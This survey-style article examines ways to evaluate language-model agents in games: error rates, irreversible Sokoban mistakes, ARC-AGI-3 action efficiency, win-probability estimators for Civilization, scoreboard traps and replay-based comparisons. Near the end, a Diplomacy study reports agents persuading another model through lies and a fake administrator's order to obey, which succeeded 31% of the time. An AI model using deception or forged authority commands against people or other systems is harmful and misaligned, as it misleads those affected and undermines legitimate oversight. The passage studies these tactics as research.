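| 1 | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3 | Left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4 | Middle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | Right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | Middle | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
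| 7 | Left | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Yes |

The method also detects the twelve-step loop that GVGAI-LLM's four-step rule misses. Closing the loop increases $c$, and every step from the third lap onward counts as an error.

The method sometimes labels the wrong step as an error. In one example from the paper, an agent comes out of a side branch, walks one cell past the junction and turns round. $S$ stays the same when the agent overshoots and increases when it steps back, so the correction is labelled as the error. Error rates over a whole game are therefore more reliable than the label on any single step. Park and colleagues calculate these rates by dividing the number of errors of each type by the number of steps on which that type was possible.

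Across the 13 models tested, the logarithm of the exploration error rate explained 95% of the variation in success rates, while the exploitation error rate explained less than 1%. The exploration error rate therefore adds little to a ranking by final score. Failure may also partly cause exploration errors, because an agent that fails to find the goal keeps wandering and making errors until its steps run out.

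The error rates are more useful when the success rate doesn't change. In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced the random codes with names from a pasta recipe. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in 25% of games with either set of names, but with the recipe names its exploration error rate rose from 0.181 to 0.241 and its exploitation error rate fell from 0.091 to 0.015. It got worse at searching and better at using what it had found, and the two effects seem to have cancelled out.

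The researchers also changed the harness. They added a summary of visited cells, frontier cells and pending tasks to each prompt, all of which the agent could have worked out from earlier messages. Each row below covers 27 games:

| Model | Summary | Success | Exploration errors | Exploitation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | No | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 |
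| GPT-4.1 | No | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 |

Much of the wandering evidently happened because the agents failed to keep track of the map, which a few lines of ordinary code could fix. These rates shouldn't be used to rank agents. Without the summary, GPT-4.1 made more errors of both types in the table than Flash Lite but succeeded in three more games. Park and colleagues warn that the rates depend on the path an agent takes, since one that finds tasks early spends its remaining steps in different situations from one that doesn't.

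### The step that loses a puzzle

On Park's maps, a wasted step costs only time. In Sokoban, a single step can make the puzzle impossible. The player has to push boxes onto goal squares, but can push only one at a time and can never pull. In this small level, P is the player, B the box, G the goal and # a wall:

```
Start       After one push to the right

######      ######
#GPB.#      #G.PB#
#....#      #....#
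######      ######
```

The solution takes six moves: down, right, right, up, left, left. The player walks around the box and pushes it to the goal from the other side. If the player instead moves right first, the box ends up in the corner. The player would have to stand to the right of the box to push it left, or above it to push it down, but both squares are walls. The game doesn't indicate that the box is stuck and keeps accepting moves. With a limit of 100 steps, the player can spend the other 99 walking around and altering the grid, but none of them can change the result.

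Let $W(s) = 1$ if some sequence of moves from state $s$ solves the level, and 0 otherwise. The *first irreversible error* is the step $t$ for which $W(s_t) = 1$ and $W(s_{t+1}) = 0$. Each game has at most one such step. If $W(s)$ is taken as the value of state $s$, it is also the only step with any regret.

Suppose two agents each solve two levels out of ten. Agent A makes the other eight unsolvable within its first few pushes, while Agent B keeps them solvable but runs out of steps. A higher step limit could help only B; A needs to look further ahead before it pushes. Measuring irreversible errors cannot replace counting solved levels, because an agent that never touches a box makes no such errors. The step number of an error also has to be compared with the level's length, since step 10 is early in a level that takes 200 moves and late in one that takes 12.

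This step can be hard to find. Checking for boxes in corners is easy, but a level is often lost before a box reaches one. If the goal in the example were in the bottom row, the level would be unsolvable from the start, because a box against the top wall can only slide along it. A corner check would detect this too late or not at all. Finding a solution by search proves that a position is still solvable, but failing to find one proves nothing unless the search covers every possibility. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs a search from each state and records dead ends as well as good paths to train a model to look ahead. Because it only samples possible continuations, its records could confirm that a level was still solvable but not that it was lost.

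The number of levels solved can hide how training has changed an agent. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on Sokoban by ordinary reinforcement learning, and its single-attempt success rate rose from 16.3% to 25.6%. But the share of levels it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 47.3% to 34.0%, which suggests that its attempts had become more alike. The model may have learned to repeat the same push that makes a level unsolvable, or it may have been running out of steps in the same way each time. Finding the first irreversible error in each attempt would distinguish these cases.

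The same question arises in GVGAI-LLM. Gemini 3 Flash won 68% of its games on computer-generated Sokoban levels but only 4% on levels designed by people. Li, Lin and colleagues blame irreversible early mistakes, which is plausible, but they don't report when the levels became unsolvable. On one of the human-designed levels, 74.5% of the model's steps immediately undid the previous one. The model must mostly have been pacing, not pushing a box back and forth as the paper says, because to push a box back the player has to walk around to its far side, which takes several steps in different directions. The reversal rate also doesn't show whether the level was already unsolvable by then.

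### Counting actions against people

An agent can avoid loops and dead ends and still take far more actions than it needs. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, compares its number of actions with the number that people needed. If a typical person completes a level in $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the score for that level is

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

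An agent scores 0.25 on a level if it takes twice as many actions as the person, and 0 if it doesn't finish. Only actions that affect the game count, so reasoning and tool calls don't lower the score. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count more. In a five-level game, an agent that matches the person's action count on the first four levels but never finishes the last scores $10/15$, or 66.7%. If it finishes the last level with twice as many actions as the person, it scores $(10 + 5 \times 0.25)/15$, or 75%.

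$h$ is the median action count among first-time players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of those players is even. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers 458 participants, explains that $h$ was originally the second-best player's count. The organisers changed this after finding a level where one unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions. The median can still depend on very few people. Only two of the 14 people who tried the game bp35 finished it, so $h$ for its last level is the higher of their two counts.

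The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. A score that low could come from an agent that fails every level or from one that completes them all but takes more than ten times as many actions as a human. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the same two features had already tripled GPT-5.6's scores. Action efficiency, like the error rates on Park's maps, therefore depends on the whole agent, including the harness.

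The latest results are higher still. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the fuller harness. The winner of the benchmark's open competition, where entries have to run offline on limited hardware, scored 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open-source model on a single graphics card. The system's agents test their ideas about a game's rules with short batches of actions and save what they learn in files.

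ARC Prize found that once a frontier model works out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The organisers had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games. If the finding is right, action efficiency now adds less information beyond the number of levels completed than its designers intended. The cap on level scores also hides differences in action counts among the top-scoring agents. GPT-6 Astra, in its fuller harness and at the highest reasoning setting, used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average. An agent that used only 10% fewer on every level would also score 100%.

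## Estimating who is ahead during a game

Comparing action counts with a human baseline suits puzzles that each player solves alone. In a long game against rivals, researchers want to know who is ahead at each point, and raw counts often don't show this. Five minutes into Swerdlow's Brood War matches, for example, Claude Fable had more workers and buildings than Astra but a smaller army. *From Winning to Understanding*, a benchmark built on the war game Red Alert, logs similar quantities alongside wins and losses, including economic growth, combat losses and how much of the map a player can see. A statistical model can weigh such quantities against each other to produce a *win-probability estimate*, which is a player's estimated chance of winning at a given turn.

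### Learning from finished games

The method comes from sport. *Estimating an NBA player's impact on his team's chances of winning* (2016) mentions estimates for baseball from the 1960s. The simplest versions use a fixed formula, and Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, describe one for basketball. If the home team leads by $\ell$ points after a share $t$ of the game, its chance of winning is

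$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ell + (1-t)\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{1-t}}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is the home team's usual advantage over a whole game, $\sigma$ measures how much final margins vary, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If there is no home advantage and $\sigma$ is 12 points, a six-point lead at half-time gives a 76% chance of winning, and the same lead with a tenth of the game left gives 94%.

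Kolasani and colleagues also use a fixed formula in LLM CHESS. They average Lichess's winning chances over all of a model's moves to see whether the model held the better position for most of the game. A fixed formula works here because a chess engine has already reduced each position to one number.

No single number shows who is ahead in a game with cities, technologies and armies, so researchers use a model to learn from finished games how much each of these counts. They record every player's situation on every turn. After each game, they label the winner's turns 1 and everyone else's turns 0. They then fit a model that predicts the label from the situation. On each turn of a new game, the fitted model can estimate each player's probability of winning.

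Estimating a team's chance of winning by counting past results would be unreliable in rare situations. Over seven NBA seasons, the home team trailed by 18 points after five minutes only once, and it won, so counting would give every home team in that position a 100% chance of winning. A fitted model avoids this by also using results from similar situations.

The labels contain less information than the same number of independent labels would, because all the turns of a game share one result. To measure the effect, Brill and colleagues simulated a toy version of American football in which the ball moves at random, so that they could calculate the true win probability on every play. They generated 4,101 games of 56 plays each, the size of a real dataset. A model fitted to these plays was only as accurate as one fitted to half as much independent data. Intervals around its estimates had to be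 6.3 percentage points wide on average to contain the true value 90% of the time. The model's bias was worst early in the game.

### Testing an estimator

*Ranking accuracy*, usually called AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen turn of an eventual winner gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen turn of an eventual loser. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving them all would leave it unchanged.

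The *Brier score* and *log loss* also test the size of the estimates. If $p_i$ is an estimate and $y_i$ is 1 for an eventual winner and 0 for a loser, then over $N$ estimates

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2,$$

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right].$$

Lower scores are better on both measures. An estimate of 90% for a player who goes on to lose adds 0.81 to the Brier sum and 2.30 to the log-loss sum. An estimate of 99% would add 0.98 and 4.61, so log loss penalizes overconfidence much more heavily.

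Both measures need a baseline. In an eight-player game, an estimator that always gave each player a 12.5% chance of winning would have a Brier score of 0.109 and a log loss of 0.377. These scores look good only because seven of the eight players lose.

The test games must also be separate from the training games. If researchers trained a model on some turns of a game and tested it on the others, it could score well by matching them to a game whose winner it had memorised. Researchers should also break results down by stage, since an estimator that worked only on the last few turns would add little information beyond the final score. They can also compare different kinds of estimator. If these estimators rank the players the same way, the ranking doesn't depend on the quirks of one model, although estimators trained on the same games can still share errors.

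### Seven language models in Civilization V

*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Civilization V, in which players build empires over hundreds of turns and can win by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. On each turn, the language model reads a written report, then chooses a victory goal, technologies and policies. It also sets its attitude to each rival and 34 weights for priorities such as attack, expansion and gold. The built-in AI from Vox Populi, a community modification of the game, moves the units and runs the cities.

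*Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, tested this division of labour in 2,327 complete games with two open-weight models. The models' win rates and in-game scores were statistically tied with those of the built-in AI, although their styles of play differed.

CivBench has 307 eight-player games and covers seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5. Each model played in two harnesses. In "Simple" it read the full report, and in "Briefed" a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, first summarised the sections on cities, military matters and events. Another 50 games included a "null" agent that picked technologies and policies at random and kept all other settings at their defaults. Chen and colleagues added 194 games between copies of the built-in AI, for a total of 551 games to train and test the estimators.

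Win counts would have been nearly useless for Sonnet 4.5, the most expensive model, because it played only 28 games in each harness. An average player would win 3.5 of 28 eight-player games, and luck alone would often change that by two wins in either direction.

The estimators used 23 features of each player's situation, covering technology, culture, economy, growth, religion, influence, war, public happiness and the in-game score. Chen and colleagues compared seven estimators, and tested each only on games left out of its training. These are the results for the main types:

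| Estimator | AUC | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds for everyone | 0.500 | 0.377 | 0.109 |
| In-game score only | 0.825 | 0.291 | 0.088 |
| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.280 | 0.085 |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.856 | 0.270 | 0.082 |
| Neural network comparing all players | 0.865 | 0.260 | 0.079 |

The neural network gives each player $i$ a strength $u_i$ that depends on everyone's situation that turn, and converts the strengths into probabilities that add up to one:

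$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

Predicting the winner from the in-game score alone achieves almost three quarters of the network's improvement in log loss over giving every player equal odds. But the score predicted well only in games that ended in conquest. Players who win by science, culture or diplomacy often don't lead on score, so an evaluation that relied on it would favour agents that play for conquest.

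The network's advantage shrank when Chen and colleagues put games with language models and games without them in separate training and test sets. Its AUC fell to 0.844, against 0.813 for the score, and its lead in log loss dropped from 0.031 to 0.019. Some of what it had learned was therefore specific to the kind of player. This matters for a benchmark meant to rate new models, because their games may differ from both kinds.

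The weights seem mostly sensible. In the logistic regression, if nothing else changes, falling one standard deviation further behind the leader in technology halves a player's odds of winning, from a 12.5% chance to 6.7%, for example. A few weights look odd, such as a negative one for science output, because the features overlap and the regression splits their shared effect somewhat arbitrarily.

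To see what the neural network relied on, Chen and colleagues swapped one group of features at a time between turns and measured how much the log loss rose. Growth, influence and the in-game score all mattered, but military features mattered little, even in games won by conquest. They suggest that the score already reflects military strength, and that a model given one turn at a time can't account for how a war is developing. So an agent two turns from capturing a capital could get the same estimate as one whose attack has stalled.

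The dataset also has fewer than a seventh as many games as the football simulation and many more features, so the estimate for a single turn is probably quite uncertain. Averaging over many turns and games reduces random error, but it can't remove a bias for or against a certain style of play.

### From probabilities to ratings

To rate the agents, Chen and colleagues first average each player's estimates over the game, with weights that rise from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. They divide the result by the highest average in that game to get the player's relative standing. Here is an invented example with three turns and two of the eight players:

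| Player | Start | Halfway | End | Weighted average | Relative standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.467 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

If A wins this game, the winner is not the player with the best standing. This happened in 146 of the 551 games (26.5%), for instance when a player completed a surprise science victory. Chen and colleagues correct the standings in these games so that the winner ranks first. Without the correction, the ten highest-rated agents stay in the same order, and a few adjacent agents further down swap places.

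The frequency of these games is a bigger concern than the correction. The eventual winner may really have come from behind, or the estimator may have missed a strength the winner had all along, and we can't tell which from the results alone. The estimates also reflect how players in the training games usually finished from a given position, so they would undervalue an agent that was unusually good at turning positions into wins.

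Next, a regression removes the effect of each player's civilisation, since some have better bonuses than others. Skipping this step moves some agents by two or three places. Finally, Chen and colleagues fit Bradley–Terry ratings to the adjusted standings. An eight-player game has 28 pairs of players, and the standings show who is ahead in all of them, while the winner's identity shows this for only seven.

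On this scale, the built-in AI has 1500 points. No agent was clearly better, but four were statistically level with it: Kimi K2.5 Briefed (1503), Sonnet 4.5 Simple (1497), Qwen 3.5 Briefed (1496) and MiniMax M2.5 Briefed (1491). The null agent had 1339, so it should still finish ahead of the built-in AI in 28% of pairings. The low-level play that all agents share evidently determines much of the result, so the ratings measure only the part that strategic choices can change.

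The harness mattered as much as the model. Briefings raised Kimi K2.5 by 67 points and Qwen 3.5 by 75, but lowered Sonnet 4.5 by 99. The schedule may also have mattered, because both versions of Sonnet 4.5 played in the same games and usually pursued science. Chen and colleagues think the two versions reduced each other's chances.

Separate ratings by victory goal are less reliable. MiniMax M2.5 Simple had its best rating in games where it mainly pursued diplomacy, but it played only 15 such games, and the paper gives that rating as 1713 in one place and 1659.7 in another. The agents also chose their own goals, so MiniMax may have turned to diplomacy mostly when it was already doing well with it. The turn-by-turn estimates can also show how well an agent was doing when it changed its goal.

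To find out how many games a rating needs to settle, Chen and colleagues held all other results fixed and added one agent's games in order. Sonnet 4.5 Simple settled near its final rating within 20 games. Qwen 3.5 Simple began at about 1550 after a few strong games, fell to 1450 after 20, and reached about 1425 after 50 to 60. Kimi K2.5 Simple's rating was unstable for 40 games and also needed 50 to 60 to settle. The Sonnet result is the weakest of the three because Sonnet played only 28 games, which left little room for its rating to drift. Chen and colleagues give no matching curve for ratings based on wins alone, so the test doesn't measure how many games the estimates save.

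### The other CivBench

Another benchmark called *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) has a different design. It puts a single language model against the built-in opponents in Civilization VI and lets the model control everything, down to individual units, through 76 tools. The agent receives only the information its tool calls return, so if it never calls the tool that shows each player's progress towards victory, it can't detect that a rival is about to win.

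The 23 full games reported cost $31 to $229 each in model fees. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of eight games, Gemini 3.1 Pro one of six, GPT-5.4 none of eight, and Kimi K2.5 lost its only game. Differences this small could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.53$).

The *normalised score*, which is the agent's in-game score divided by the winner's, didn't separate the models either ($p = 0.59$). It depends on how strong the winner was, so an agent that develops well alongside one powerful rival can get a lower normalised score than an agent that develops poorly among weak ones. Raw scores during play separated the models slightly better. By turn 150, Gemini averaged 416 points, Claude 394 and GPT-5.4 320, but games by the same model typically differed by about 85 points, so this gap is only suggestive.

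Andrews and colleagues also tested whether 13 measures differed more between models than between games by the same model. The share of the map explored by turn 100 gave the strongest result ($p = 0.0065$). With 13 measures tested, though, at least one result that strong would turn up by chance about one time in twelve.

They therefore examined what the agents did. Written guidance told every agent to check victory progress every 20 turns, but the agents checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of the 20 defeats, the agent never checked during the last 20 turns, although the tool would have revealed the threat. Checking might not have prevented those defeats, and Andrews and colleagues don't claim that it would have.

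They also compared plans with actions. Each agent kept a diary, and another language model extracted its concrete commitments, such as founding a second city. Agents received full credit for carrying out a commitment within ten turns and half credit for partial completion. Their scores ranged from 48.2% (Claude) to 65.8% (Gemini). Extending the limit to 20 turns raised the overall score only from 57.7% to 63.4%. But the measure counts a sensible change of plan as a failure, and it covers just 142 commitments from 13 games.

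Wilkinson describes one of the benchmark's games in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026). By the middle of the game, the agent had the best trade network on the map, alliances on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach, but French culture had been spreading through every city for a hundred turns. When the agent finally noticed, it attacked Toulouse with nuclear weapons, and France still won. A count of trade routes and allies would have put the agent ahead for much of the time that French culture was spreading.

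### Scoreboard traps

A *scoreboard trap* is a pair of positions in which the one with the higher in-game score leads to the worse final result. Suppose two players are 40 turns into a 120-turn game. Player A has 20 points, three developed cities and no room to expand. Player B has 15 points because it has spent its resources on settlers, but it will soon have six cities. If positions like A's end with 40 points on average and positions like B's with 52, the pair is a trap, and anyone who judged the players by their scores at turn 40 would pick the wrong one.

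In October, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, measured how common such pairs are in eight games:

| Game | In-game score or substitute | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race to bring pieces home | 8.1% |
| Catan | Public victory points | 14.4% |
| Chess | Value of the pieces on the board | 16.0% |
| Hearts | Penalty points compared with the table | 17.7% |
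| Freeciv | In-game score | 26% |
| 2048 | Running score | 31.2% |
| Go (9×9) | Area controlled | 38.8% |
| Othello | Difference in discs | 68.2% |

A rate above 50% means that the score is misleading more often than not. In Othello, always picking the position with the smaller disc count would work better than picking the one with the larger count. These rates come from games between programs, several of them deliberately weak, and the Hearts players moved at random, so the rates might well differ for stronger players.

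Freeciv is a free game modelled on Civilization, and Liu and colleagues use a player's own final score as the result. In the first tenth of a game, 55% of pairs are traps, compared with 8% in the last tenth. Part of that fall is automatic, because the current score gets closer to the final score as the game nears its end. In CivBench, which uses Civilization V, the result is a win or a loss, so the score can be misleading until the last turn.

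Liu and colleagues also report that the in-game score predicts less well in longer games. The trap rate was 30% in 60-turn games and 54% in 80-turn games. However, they used only ten games of each length, and the 120-turn games in their main collection had a rate of 26%, so length can't be the whole explanation.

### Replaying the game from a saved position

To identify a trap, one has to know where each position leads. To find out, Liu and colleagues save a position, restart the game from it eight times with different random seeds, and let Freeciv's built-in AI play every side to the end. The value of the position is the player's average final score over the eight replays. A pair counts only if the two averages differ by more than twice their pooled standard error. With a pooled error of 4 points, the 12-point gap in the example would count, but a 7-point gap wouldn't.

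Replays largely avoid the problem that Brill and colleagues found. In an ordinary record, all the turns of a game share a single result, but with replays each saved position gets eight results of its own. The method requires a game that can save and restore its exact state, and it takes a lot of computing. Its values are also based on the built-in AI playing the rest of the game, so an agent that fights wars better than the built-in AI might do well from a position with a low value.

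Liu and colleagues then showed pairs of Freeciv positions to five frontier models and one small open-weight model, and asked which position would end with the higher score. The six models chose correctly in 77% to 82% of ordinary pairs but in only 26% to 34% of trap pairs. Warning the frontier models that visible scores can mislead raised their accuracy on trap pairs to only 32% to 38%. The models apparently followed the score most of the time. The pattern was less uniform in other games. In Othello, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 81% of trap pairs but did no better than chance on ordinary pairs.

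They also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge which of two positions is better. They trained it on 10,800 pairs, using results from the replays and from an agent's own games as the correct answers. It picked the better position in 77.5% of trap pairs and 87.8% of other pairs. If 26% of pairs are traps, it would be right 85% of the time, compared with 74% for picking the higher score and 69% for GPT-6 Astra, the best frontier model on traps.

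A judge's accuracy on traps depended heavily on the source of its training answers. Liu and colleagues trained two judges on the same 3,592 pairs, one with replay results and the other with GPT-5.6 Sol's opinions. The judge trained on replay results was right on 61.0% of traps, compared with 39.1% for the one trained on Sol's opinions. The full judge also used more than the score, since it still reached 68.7% with every score hidden.

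Under a different set of Freeciv rules, the judge's accuracy on traps fell to 59.2%. GPT-6 Astra reached 48.8% under those rules, and the judge's lead over the best frontier model was no longer statistically clear. This kind of judge may need new replays whenever the rules change.

### Using the judge to train an agent

A better estimate of who is ahead should also make a better training signal. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a Freeciv agent from the small model Qwen3-8B, with rewards from the final score, the in-game score or the judge. Training began near the end of the game and moved to earlier starting points in four phases. The table gives the improvement in average final score during the phase with 80 turns left, and the average final score in full 120-turn games after the last phase:

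| Reward | Improvement with 80 turns left | Final score in full games |
|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 5.04 | 23.21 |
| In-game score | 0.83 | 23.29 |
| Judge | 8.94 | 21.30 |
| In-game score early, judge later | not tested | 22.37 |
| Final score early, judge later | not tested | 23.35 |

With 80 turns left, the judge was clearly the best reward. Over full games, agents trained with the judge alone did worse than agents trained with either simpler reward, partly because rivals eliminated them more often, and elimination counts as a score of zero. Using the final score for the early turns and the judge for the later ones gave the highest result, but its lead over using the final score alone was a negligible 0.14 points.

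The judge's estimates barely distinguished stronger early positions from weaker ones. In turns 10 to 29 of the agents' own games, their rank correlation with the final score was only about 0.1, compared with about 0.35 for the in-game score. The in-game score also had the higher correlation at every later stage. In turns 50 to 69, for example, its correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.54 to 0.60 for the judge.

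This is compatible with the judge's success on traps, because traps were rare when Liu and colleagues compared pairs of the agents' games that began from different positions. In turns 50 to 69, only 3.7% of those pairs were traps, so the position with the higher in-game score was the better one 96% of the time. A lucky start raises both the current score and the final one, which makes the current score look like a good predictor. When both games began from the same saved position, neither had a luckier start, and 21.9% of pairs were traps.

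## Comparing two agents from the same position

Starting two agents from the same position also lets us compare their decisions fairly, which we can rarely do with ordinary game records. Suppose two agents choose the same move in 95% of positions, and agreement in one position is independent of agreement in the others. The chance that they make the same first 100 moves is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, and they have probably diverged by move 14. After that they face different problems. If agent A is defending a lost position on turn 60 while agent B is attacking, we learn little about which agent decides better by comparing their moves on that turn.

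Researchers have four ways around this:

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Give both agents the same saved states | The state behind each choice | One extra decision per state |
| Branch from one state and let each agent play on | The starting state | Many continuations, and a game that can restore a saved state |
| Find the first difference and value both continuations | Everything before the two differing moves | Decisions from both agents at every step, plus continuations or a reference player |
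| Align recorded games by event | The event only | No new play |

### Same states, two choices

In *Shallow decision-making analysis in General Video Game Playing*, Bravi, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2018) used the first method on conventional game programs. Their software sent each game state to two programs, a "main" and a "shadow", and recorded both choices, but carried out only the main program's choice. They then counted how often the two choices matched.

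Agreement needs a baseline, because many agents don't even agree with themselves. If two agents have policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, their expected agreement in state $s$ is

$$\sum_a \pi_1(a \mid s)\,\pi_2(a \mid s).$$

An agent that picks at random between two equally good moves agrees with itself half the time, so 50% agreement with another agent would not be evidence that the two differ. Bravi and colleagues therefore also compared each program with itself.

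Bravi and colleagues compared 18 programs, 15 of them variants of one tree-search program, in five small video games. In Camel Race, the player only has to keep moving right. Among twelve of the variants, most pairs agreed on more than 80% of moves, but only two variants won every race, and those two agreed on every move. A few wrong steps were enough to lose. In Racebet, most moves make no difference until the end, and agreement was about 25%, which is the chance level with four actions. In Brainman, the researchers traced the similarity of four variants to a shared rule that kept them away from movable objects. The key to the exit is a movable object, so the rule made winning harder.

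Agreement therefore measures only how similar the two agents' choices are. To find out which of two different moves is better, researchers need regret or another way to value moves. They should also run the comparison twice, with each agent as the main agent once, because the main agent determines which states come up.

### Branching and playing on

Saved states can show what move each agent would make next, but not whether it can follow up on that move. To test this, researchers restore a state and let each agent continue playing from it. The Freeciv replays worked similarly, except that the built-in AI played every side.

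One continuation per agent is rarely enough. If A wins 60% of the time from some position and B wins 50%, the standard error of the difference with 50 continuations each is about 10 percentage points, as large as the difference itself. With 400 each, the standard error falls to 3.5 points.

Branching also needs a control, in which the original agent plays on from the same state with nothing changed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* to study Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify and vote out hidden werewolves. They saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed the days with one player's messages reworded, for example in simpler language. In control replays with no rewording, 14.2% of the other players' votes still differed from the original game. With simpler language, about 16.3% differed. Without the control, the effect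 of the wording would have looked almost eight times as large. Even the 2.1-point difference could be chance, and no effect on votes or night actions was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

A control is still needed at temperature 0. Gonuguntla (2026) tested this in *The Replay Gap* with coding agents, which raise the same problem as game agents. She interrupted tasks partway through and continued them with either the same model, as a control, or a different one. At temperature 0, a small Qwen model departed from its own earlier actions in more than 90% of control branches, and a larger one did so in about half. The two models ran in different compressed formats, so the difference between their rates may come from the software that served them.

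A language model's state also includes the earlier messages, notes and plans it has been given, not only the board. In Gonuguntla's experiment, the new model received all of the old model's messages, and she notes that it inherits some of the old model's style from them. A game agent that takes over another agent's notes and plans may likewise play differently from one that has played since the first turn. Researchers could instead give the new agent only a description of the position, but then it would have no memory of the game.

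### Valuing the first difference

Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, combine these two methods. Their algorithm follows one agent, the leader, and compares its choice in every state with a second agent's. When the choices differ, the second agent plays on for a few steps. The algorithm then restores the state and follows the leader to the next disagreement. At the end, the agents swap roles.

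Many disagreements don't matter. Two drivers may overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore compares where each agent is after $h$ steps:

$$\text{importance} = |V(s^{L}_{+h}) - V(s^{D}_{+h})|.$$

Here $s^{L}_{+h}$ and $s^{D}_{+h}$ are the states reached by the leader and the second agent, and $V$ is the sum of both agents' rescaled valuations. In the overtaking example, the importance is zero. Amitai and Amir tested the method on the arcade game Frogger and on simulated motorway driving. People who watched clips of the most important disagreements were better at picking the stronger agent than people who watched clips chosen for each agent separately.

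The programs in that study had learned to put a number on every action, which language models don't normally do. A reference player can supply the numbers instead. If A plays $a$ and B plays $b$ in state $s$, then

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = r(s,b) - r(s,a),$$

so the difference in value is simply the difference in regret. But since these values depend on the reference player's later moves, an engine may prefer a sharp attack that the agent can't carry through.

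If the agents play on themselves, researchers can separate the effect of the move from the effect of later play. In this invented example, each agent takes over after each of the two moves, and the table gives its win rate:

| | A plays on | B plays on |
|---|---|---|
| After A's move | 60% | 35% |
| After B's move | 55% | 40% |

Each agent does slightly better after its own move than after the other's, but A does much better than B after either move. Most of A's advantage comes from later play, so comparing only the first moves where the agents differ would miss it.

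### Aligning games by event

When new play is impossible or too expensive, researchers can compare recorded games at similar moments, such as the founding of a third city, instead of on the same turn. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, then move at the same time to capture supply centres. During play, each power rates its relationship with every other power from enemy (−2) to ally (+2). These ratings usually fall as a power grows, so a plain average would make a successful agent look like a poor diplomat. The paper therefore compares ratings at equal military size. Measured this way, other powers viewed the two highest-scoring models, o3 and Kimi-K2, very differently, and o3 kept good relationships even with a large army.

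Aligning games at an event controls for only one feature of the situation, and it drops every game that never reaches the event. If agent A founds a third city in every game but agent B does so only in the best half of its games, comparing them at the third city makes B look better than it is.

### Critical State Analysis in Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues also use branching, in a procedure they call *Critical State Analysis*. They pick a key moment, change one thing, such as an agent's instructions, and replay a single phase of the game 30 to 120 times. This takes about an eightieth of the tokens needed to play the same number of full games, and 120 replays can cost less than $10. They choose the moments by judgement, and they built the position for their main experiment by hand.

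In that position, all the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. The agent playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve its relationships, using one of six strategies: reason, a sincere apology, lies, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a fake administrator's order to obey. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini took turns as Turkey, with 20 trials per strategy, and Mistral-Small played the other powers. An attempt succeeded if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

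The fake command succeeded 31% of the time and lies 11%. Lies and apologies worked much better than reason, empathy or fairness. GPT-4.1-mini achieved almost nothing without the fake command, and the other two models were more persuasive. The comparison is fair because all three models started from the same position against the same opponents, but it is narrow because it covers only one artificial position and one target model. The replays ended after the negotiation, so they don't show whether anyone stopped attacking Turkey.

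Replays also helped improve prompts. According to an appendix in the 2025 version of *Democratizing Diplomacy*, three changes raised the share of orders that succeeded: repeating the list of possible moves, leaving out past orders, and using 12 examples to explain support orders, in which one unit backs another. Yet the explanation hardly improved support orders, and most of the gain came in ordinary moves.

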